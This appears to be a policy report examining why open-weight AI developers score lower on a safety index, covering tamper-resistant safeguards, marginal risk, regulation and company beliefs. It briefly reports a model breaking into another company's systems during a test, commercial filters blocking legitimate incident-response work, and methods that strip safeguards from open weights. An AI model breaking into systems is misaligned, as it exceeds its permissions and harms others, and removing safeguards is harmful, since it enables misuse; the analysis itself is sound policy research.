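One of the Index's 37 indicators, on whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, comes close to measuring whether the company releases its weights. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where the main filters stay on, from full release of the weights, where users may be able to disable every protection. The institute records "frontier model weights protected" for all six companies with closed flagship models and full release for the other three.

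An open-weight developer could in theory do well on safety by adding safeguards that resist tampering. But no known safeguard does so reliably, so in practice a developer can do well only by keeping the weights private.

Critics can fairly call this biased if the Index is supposed to measure how careful companies are. A developer that tested its model thoroughly and found little danger would get the same entry as one that tested nothing. Part of the finding that open-weight developers score lower would then be true by definition.

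The institute can reply that the indicator belongs to the Current Harms domain, which covers demonstrated outcomes rather than effort. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer chose to make that possible. Leaving this out would make the most easily altered models look safer than they are.

The indicator is a reasonable measure of risk, but we should not use it to judge whether open-weight developers take less care in their other work.

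Excluding this indicator would change little. If reviewers weigh the nine indicators in Current Harms equally, it can move a company's overall score by at most 0.08 points, while the gap between open-weight and closed developers is 1.07. Reviewers may give it more weight, but even dropping the whole domain would widen the gap. When calculated from letter grades converted to points, the gap would grow from 1.16 to about 1.25, because Current Harms is one of the domains where open-weight developers are least far behind.

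The institute also describes similar releases differently. It notes "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the older open models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba, but not for OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma. Yet Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistance training in the documents for gpt-oss or Gemma 3. The wording favours OpenAI and Google, two of the three leading companies, but we can't tell whether it affected any grades.

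The privacy indicator, by contrast, gives credit for open weights. Half of it covers whether a company trains on users' conversations by default, which all nine companies do, with exceptions for some business customers. The other half covers whether people can run the company's best model privately, which DeepSeek and Z.ai allow. With equal weighting, allowing private use is worth up to 0.04 points, which could offset about half of the fine-tuning penalty.

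The institute's privacy entry also credits Meta with making its frontier weights available for private hosting, although the fine-tuning entry correctly treats Meta's flagship as closed. The privacy entry may date from when Meta's flagship was Llama 4.

### When similar models are already available

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review published by the British government, describes estimating marginal risk as one way to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

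Publishing a new model leaves attackers no better off if they can already download another model that would help them at least as much, even after they tamper with the new one. The release may then be acceptable even if the new model is dangerous in itself.

This reasoning can justify less testing. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard evaluation for models that match them, and simplified evaluation for models well below them. Concentrating limited resources on the most capable models makes sense, but most open-weight developers trail the closed frontier, so they are the most likely to qualify for lighter testing.

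The second premise also needs its own evidence, because a model can be weaker in general and still be unusually good at a dangerous task. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws using hacking tasks in controlled environments. A developer that relied only on general benchmarks could miss such a strength.

The American company Thinking Machines used the marginal risk argument but also tested its models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why the company published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models it says are not at the frontier. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The explanation includes no scores, so readers can't judge from it how close the comparison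 was. OpenAI also combined tampering tests with a marginal risk argument when it released gpt-oss.

The result also depends on which models a developer uses for comparison. Thinking Machines used other open-weight models, while Tse and colleagues based the level of testing on a comparison with closed frontier models. A closed model is a poor baseline for misuse, because attackers normally face its filters and monitoring. An open-weight model that trails the best closed model by several months could still give attackers something new if it were the strongest model they could run without those controls.

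The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline keeps rising. If a hypothetical rule let every developer publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, ten releases could make the most dangerous available model about 63% more dangerous without anyone breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about small increases adding up.

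*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Each new release could therefore seem to add little, even though the available models were already close to expert level on this test.

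Tse and colleagues try to address the problem with absolute limits. They advise developers to suspend a release if the model crosses a "red line" for a serious danger such as biological weapons, whatever competitors have published, and to check periodically whether small increases have added up to a large one. These limits would stop the baseline from rising forever, but only if most developers adopted them.

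The marginal-risk argument plausibly explains some of the missing tests, but the evidence is indirect. Most of the open-weight model families in RAND's review met none of its criteria for evaluation. We would expect this if developers used the argument as an excuse not to test, but also if they lacked money, staff or interest. Thinking Machines and OpenAI accepted the argument and still did the tests it requires.

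### Safeguards that do not yet hold, and practices that remain

An open-weight developer needs safeguards in the weights that still work after other people retrain the model. The most promising safeguard of this kind is data filtering, which removes hazardous documents before training. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that received their safeguards after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

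Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data have withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for the best safeguards added after training.

Filtering seems to work best when developers remove material on a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow scientific topics or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter out because defenders need much of it too.

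Users can also give a model information it never learned. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with little knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. A model with web search might find such material itself. Thinking Machines also raises the possibility that a capable model could work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning.

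Methods applied after training have done worse. One of them, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Methods that resist longer attacks often make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Customers who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

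It would be unfair to mark a developer down for lacking a reliable safeguard that nobody has. But the weakness of these tools is also a reason to test more carefully before release. Tse and colleagues recommend several practices that do not depend on controlling the model afterwards:

| Practice | What the developer does | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Removes hazardous material before training | Moonshot, by its own account | Users can supply the missing information |
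| Worst-case evaluation | Alters a copy as an attacker would and tests it | OpenAI, Thinking Machines | A real attacker may find a better method |
| Staged release | Widens access in steps before publishing the weights | Z.ai, with GLM-5.3 | The last step is irreversible |
| Outside audit | Lets independent experts examine the model first | OpenAI, Thinking Machines | The experts usually cannot stop the release |

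Tse and colleagues want auditors to have the weights, because auditors cannot find out what an altered copy would do by sending questions through an API. They also recommend sorting models into three zones. Green means full release, but only if the developer would also accept the risk from altered copies. Yellow means restricted or staged access, and red means suspending the release.

Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks. It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The same source contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of hacking.

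The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to look for flaws and the company time to strengthen its safeguards. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. Thinking Machines argues that developers should widen access only when the evidence supports it, and that a staged release need not end with publishing the weights. A framework that Z.ai helped to write also presents leaving a dangerous capability out of training as the most durable safeguard, but Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding flaws.

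The framework appeared after the July Index faulted Z.ai for not publishing one of its own. It consists mostly of recommendations for developers in general, so it is weaker evidence about Z.ai's practice than a policy with specific commitments would be. Still, the framework makes it harder for Z.ai to argue that open-weight developers have no suitable precautions to take.

### Safety benefits that scorecards barely count

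Supporters of open weights argue that scorecards record the dangers of release and miss most of its benefits. The Index's reviewers do consider some benefits, including private hosting and a company's support for outside safety research, such as giving researchers access to its models. No indicator covers helping people defend against cyberattacks.

There is good evidence that open weights make more kinds of research possible. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines about 250 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed a model's weights. It identifies eight ways of using models in research. Five are possible only with the weights, and two mostly require them. Only prompting, which means sending the model inputs and studying its outputs, works equally well with closed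 models. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them.

Mistral, which came last on the Index in July 2026, had the model family with the most papers in that sample (66). But much of the research had little to do with safety, and some papers were about compressing models or measuring how fast they ran on different hardware. Miller and colleagues showed that researchers can do more with open weights, but did not measure whether the research made any model safer.

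Thinking Machines cites two specific findings from research on open weights. Changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals, and safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Such findings can help developers build better safeguards, but also help attackers remove the current ones.

Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, although attackers get the model at the same time as testers.

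In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on NVIDIA's website, signatories including Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI argue more broadly that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, as it was for software security. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Many of the signatories sell open models or the hardware and services to run them, and the letter offers arguments but no measurements.

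The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Programmers can read open-source code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. Fixes are optional in both cases, but a company has a reason to install a software update because it protects itself by doing so, whereas an attacker can keep an old copy of a model and use it against other people.

The argument that closed models create single points of failure is stronger. If many organisations depend on one provider, a fault or sudden restriction by that provider affects all of them at once. People who have their own copy of a model can keep using it.

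The best documented case of defensive use and private hosting is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at the company. Its staff submitted real attack commands and malicious code to commercial models for analysis, but the models' filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face used open models to reconstruct the attack.

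Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It adds, however, that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, though those teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

A single investigation cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines, which itself publishes open-weight models, considers the net effect on security uncertain. Defenders can use a capable model to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use the same model to attack any system that hasn't been fixed yet.

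## Explanations that lie in who the developers are

Each explanation based on who the developers are fits some companies but not others. Chinese law helps explain why Z.ai and DeepSeek publish so little about catastrophic risks, but not why Mistral, a French company that signed both main sets of voluntary commitments, came last on the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The views of Mistral's chief executive fit the company's record better, but leaders' views don't explain why xAI also failed, since Elon Musk, who runs it, has warned about AI for more than a decade. Being a few months behind the best closed models might justify later or lighter testing, but hardly justifies doing none.

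### What Chinese law asks for

China regulates AI mainly through binding rules on services, which the Future of Life Institute summarised for its reviewers. A company must file its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment before it launches a generative AI service. It must also label AI-generated content, log where its training data came from and make the model refuse certain requests. If the service produces unlawful content, the company must remove it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident. Fines can reach 50 million yuan (roughly $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend the service or revoke the company's licence.

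China's main regulation, from 2023, applies to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say it focuses on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most severe risks or specifies how developers should assess them. The closest is a draft standard from Shanghai, which lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but the evaluation it would require covers only cyberattacks. A national policy document recommends regular testing for loss of control but has no legal force.

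A Chinese developer therefore has strong legal reasons to control what its service says, and it shows the evidence of that control to a regulator rather than the public. It has little legal reason to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this difference may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments.

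If this account is right, Chinese models should do better on refusal tests than their developers do on dangerous-capability evaluations. Alibaba and Z.ai fit the prediction, since their models had high refusal rates on AIR-Bench but the companies got an F for Risk Assessment. DeepSeek works under the same national laws, but its model refused less often and the company scored lower overall. The law seems to set a minimum for some kinds of safety work and leave companies largely free to decide how much more to do.

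These rules do not stop a company from publishing a safety framework. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control. It has not published the plan because the field is changing quickly and the solutions are still uncertain. American developers publish theirs despite the same uncertainty, so this looks more like a company's choice than an effect of Chinese law.

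Chinese developers also help write the rules. DeepSeek helped draft a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, but the standard does not mention the most severe risks. Alibaba helped draft the binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. A company waiting for official guidance on catastrophic risks may therefore be able to help write it.

### Promises and laws in Europe and the United States

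At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its signatories agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations for large-scale risks and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The table shows what the nine companies on the Index had done by June 2026.

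| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Yes |
| xAI | Signed | Safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| Z.ai | Signed | No public position | No |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No public position | No |
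| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | No |

The five American signatories of the Seoul commitments kept their promise to publish a framework, but Z.ai and Mistral did not. Meta published its framework while its flagship was still open-weight, so the split is not simply between closed and open-weight developers. Signing the EU Code is an even weaker guide to a company's practice, since Mistral signed it without having a framework and Meta, which has one, refused to sign.

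Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that makes large sellers sign a separate agreement, as Moonshot's does, might not count as free and open-source.

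The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption could therefore explain sparse documentation for smaller open models, but it gives developers of the most powerful ones no reason to test less.

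Companies also influenced these rules. The institute records that Meta lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 against strict duties for general-purpose models and in favour of exemptions for open-source systems.

Mistral is the hardest case to explain by law. It works under the AI Act, signed the Code and made the Seoul promise, but the institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations for Mistral Large 3. France also belongs to the G7, which asks AI developers detailed questions about risk management through a voluntary reporting scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google submitted reports, but Mistral did not. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the EU's AI regulation workable, so the company doesn't seem to be refusing in protest. One possible reason is that enforcement had hardly begun. The institute says that compliance deadlines in Europe and the United States were still approaching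 when other companies updated their frameworks.

In the United States, the requirements come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act requires similar summaries but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar law in Illinois also requires independent audits.

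These laws suit closed developers slightly better than open-weight ones. One of the four kinds of critical incident in California's law is harm that follows from unauthorised access to the weights, which can't happen once the developer has released them publicly. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer learns of an incident. An open-weight developer cannot see most uses of its model, so it may rarely have anything to report.

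State law can explain some of the recent improvement in American frameworks but not why the frameworks exist. SaferAI had already rated all five American companies' frameworks in July 2025, before California passed SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A published framework can also mean little. xAI has one, but the institute found no procedure linking the framework's danger thresholds to decisions about release.

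### The American review that leaves out open weights

A federal review programme treats open-weight and closed models differently. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking major developers to submit new models to the government 30 days before release, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American AI companies on 4 August that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. The Standard, citing Axios, describes a wider exemption, with the review applying only to closed models. Outsiders can't check which account is right, because the government had not published the framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September.

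The exemption cannot have caused the gap on the July Index, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the August meeting. It could widen the gap later if closed developers make a habit of early outside testing and open-weight developers don't. The government can still test open-weight models without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but only after release, when anyone can download them.

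The Standard suggests that the exemption is meant to help the United States compete with China. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks the companies won more than they should have.

MacCarthy considers the argument that reviewing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards. He replies that people can do the same to closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This reply is not very convincing, because the company that hosts a closed model can watch for both and cut off the customer, and training another model leaves the original's safeguards in place.

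His example of Meta is better. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, broke into another company's systems during a test, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. If anything, the plan to publish gave Meta more reason to test the new version for the same behaviour, since it could not withdraw the model afterwards.

The programme is voluntary, which limits how much it can explain even about closed developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open-weight and closed models, according to The Straits Times. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

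### Being a few months behind

A company that trails the leaders can argue that the leaders have already explored the dangers of models as capable as its own, and that nothing terrible happened. Being behind the frontier could therefore produce a gap in testing even if publishing the weights had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

The best recent estimate of that distance comes from AISI, which in July 2026 put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

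The range depends partly on the type of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the short tasks. On the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking.

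AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, and it warns against applying the results to other fields such as biology. The narrower gap also doesn't show that open-weight models will keep up. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI does not predict in its report whether open-weight models will repeat them.

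A delay of four to seven months would explain equally late testing, but it probably doesn't explain why Z.ai has published less about its models' risks than Anthropic. The Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic a B for Risk Assessment based on evidence from before the release of Opus 4.5, so Anthropic was already documenting dangerous-capability evaluations for models that were probably worse at hacking than GLM-5.2. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and had published no comparable risk evaluation for GLM-5 either.

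Open-weight developers gain little from relying on the leaders' results, because those results often depended on safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 needed strong protections against helping with biological weapons. Meta found that Muse Spark without its safeguards reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological threats, and it released the model on the grounds that safeguards reduced the risk. An open-weight developer with a similar model would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, so the same findings would be a reason not to release it.

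Lighter testing is easier to defend for models that are years behind the best closed models or too small to pose much risk. The strongest open-weight models are only a few months behind, which is too short a lag to justify skipping the tests. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders would learn from open-weight developers' tests how much time they have left.

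Some companies' testing also doesn't match how close their models are to the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss was weaker than its best closed models, yet OpenAI gave copies of it extra training in dangerous tasks and tested them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not done this with GPT-5.5 because it does not release that model's weights. xAI has built models near the frontier but tests far less than the three leaders.

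### Money and staff

A small company may not be able to hire the people that thorough testing needs. Anthropic used nine biologists and two chemists for one part of its biology evaluation of Opus 4.7. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers with those of 12 people with doctorates on one laboratory test and 19 on another. A company with a small safety team cannot easily do the same for every release.

The institute's survey asked companies how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Of the companies that described their teams, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters. OpenAI listed teams or projects on subjects including dangerous capabilities, the inner workings of models and deceptive behaviour. Anthropic and Meta also named teams.

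The description of Z.ai's team is more informative than the team's size, because the filters and online controls it describes work only on the company's own service. The company also says it has held an emergency drill and tested its ability to roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, but a rollback would not affect downloaded copies. Z.ai has used some of its limited resources on safeguards that suit a closed developer better than an open-weight one.

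The Index does not record revenue or safety budgets, so we can't work out the share of income each company spends on safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, which gives a rough idea of the resources around the richest developers. Protecting society against risks from AI is one of the foundation's main areas, but only part of the sum will go to safety, and it is separate from the company's own testing budget.

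Some tests cost little to run once they have been built. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. AISI averaged its results over ten attempts, which would cost about $460 and $12. Building the network required experts and would cost far more, but a developer can also use public tests.

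Z.ai did use one, CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws in real software. Its technical report for GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2%. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, because Z.ai presented the score as an achievement rather than using it to decide whether the model was dangerous. Z.ai had already paid for the test, and the only missing step was to consider what the score meant for release, which costs almost nothing.

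xAI and Meta also tell against an explanation based on money. xAI could afford to train models near the frontier, but the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Meta was already one of the world's richest companies when it released Llama 4 without a public assessment under its own framework. Its safety work became easier to see after it changed its leaders and rewrote its framework, not after it became rich. In the other direction, AI21 Labs is tiny compared with Meta and still published a risk evaluation with its open-weight model.

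Money probably explains how much safety work a company can do beyond the basics, particularly in biology, where tests need scarce experts. But it doesn't explain why a company that can afford to train a very large model would do none of the cheap tests.

### Beliefs that could drive both choices

Companies may decide whether to publish their weights for reasons that also affect how much they test. A founder who thinks AI could kill millions of people might keep the weights private so that she can withdraw the model, and also hire a large team to look for dangers. A founder who considers such fears exaggerated might publish the weights and see little to test for. The first company would have better safety grades than the second because of what their founders believe, and making it publish its weights would not make it careless.

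The leaders' public statements allow a rough check:

| Company | What its leaders have said about catastrophic risk | Flagship in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25% | Closed |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed a statement on the risk of human extinction, but has sounded more optimistic since | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis signed the same statement and compares the risks with climate change | Closed |
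| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg long played down existential risk; its new AI chief has warned about bioweapons | Closed |
| xAI | Musk says that AI "could kill us all" | Closed |
| Alibaba | They rarely discuss the subject | Closed |
| Z.ai | Chief executive Peng Zhang signed a call to ban superintelligence until it is safe | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public | Open-weight |
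| Mistral | Mensch calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" | Open-weight |

The top three companies and Mistral fit the explanation well. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has said that the debate on existential risk has little scientific evidence behind it, and he says the same of the claim that language models can help make biological weapons. Someone who believes this has little reason to pay for expensive tests of that danger. His views explain Mistral's record better than European law does.

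Meta roughly fits this explanation. Its leaders began to talk more about catastrophic risk after it reorganised its AI work in 2025, and around the same time it stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model and improved its safety framework. But Meta had already published a framework in early 2025, before the reorganisation, even though Zuckerberg had described deception by AI models as a longer-term, theoretical risk in 2024.

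Z.ai and xAI are exceptions, which show that a leader's fear of AI doesn't always lead to a safety team. Z.ai's Peng is the only one of the nine chief executives to have signed the superintelligence statement, but his company publishes its flagship's weights and has an F for Risk Assessment. xAI's Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, but his company does little testing, though it keeps its flagship closed.

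There is almost no evidence of what developers at DeepSeek and Alibaba think about AI safety. According to the institute, which cites Reuters, Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so Liang's silence may not reflect his opinion. A DeepSeek researcher told a conference that he was pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society, but he was talking mostly about jobs.

Comparisons within companies give the selection account some support. If a company's beliefs drive its safety work, it should treat its open and closed models in much the same way, as OpenAI and Alibaba do. But the same pattern would appear if law or money drove safety work, because they also stay the same within a company.

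Developers can also have a commercial reason to keep weights private, whether or not they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that sells access to a model would lose customers if rivals could host the same model. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of DeepMind's parent company Google, said in 2025 that the biggest risk might be missing out on AI. Google still keeps its best models closed, and commercial interest alone is enough to explain that choice.

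A company's business may shape its public statements, rather than the other way around. Mensch argues that large companies exaggerate existential risks to win regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. The same suspicion applies to him, because his own company benefits if people dismiss those risks. The Next Web notes that Anthropic used to object to open-weight models mainly over the theft of intellectual property and now gives safety as its main concern. Anthropic may have changed its emphasis because these models became more capable, or because it found a more persuasive argument.

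A company can also weaken its commitments while its leader's warnings grow sharper. Amodei published his sharpest public warning in 2026, the same year that Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. A better test would use decisions that require a company to sacrifice something, such as delaying a model, but few outsiders know enough about those decisions to compare nine companies.

### Who buys the models

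Corporate customers may ask questions about data and testing that free chatbot users seldom ask. Companies that sell to other businesses are therefore likely to disclose more, whether or not they publish their weights.

Stanford CRFM reports that, on its 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models.

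The same pattern appears on safety. Calculated from the partial scores given earlier, the four business sellers average 16.5 of the 22 safety points and the other nine average 7.4. Customers separate high scores from low ones far better than release mode does:

| Main customers | Open-weight average (of 22) | Closed average (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 18.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 14.5 (Amazon, Writer) |
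| Consumers, or a mixture | 3.7 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta) | 9.3 (six companies) |

Among companies that sell to businesses, open-weight developers disclose more than closed ones, while among other companies they disclose less. This helps explain why the two groups' overall averages are so close. However, each subgroup contains only two to six companies, classified as open-weight or closed as of 2025.

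A developer can disclose safety information well without focusing on business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic serve both businesses and consumers, and they scored 17 and 16 points, more than Amazon or Writer. Having business customers also doesn't guarantee good safety disclosure, since a business may care more about copyright than about bioweapons. Companies that sell to businesses have their largest lead in disclosing how they build models, which a corporate lawyer would also want to know.

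This explains little about the AI Safety Index results, because the index graded none of the four companies that sell to businesses. It mainly explains the scores of the companies that make open-weight developers look good on the transparency index.

### Which explanation fits which pattern

The table shows our judgement of how well each explanation fits seven patterns from the evidence. "Fits" means the explanation predicts the pattern, "misses" means it predicts something else, and a dash means it makes no prediction. "Partly" means the explanation would account for less testing but not for a complete lack of it.

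| Observed pattern | Law and promises | Distance from the frontier | Money and staff | Leaders' beliefs | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai and DeepSeek have no framework and an F for Risk Assessment | Fits | Partly | Partly | Misses Z.ai; DeepSeek unclear | – |
| Mistral comes last on the Index | Misses | Partly | Partly | Fits | – |
| xAI fails with a closed flagship | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | – |
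| Alibaba documents neither its open nor its closed models well | Fits | Partly | Misses | Unclear | – |
| OpenAI tests its open-weight model thoroughly | – | Misses | Fits | Fits | – |
| Meta publishes a framework while its flagship is open-weight | Fits | Misses | Fits | Misses | – |
| IBM and AI21 Labs publish weights and disclose a lot about safety | – | Misses | Fits IBM only | – | Fits |
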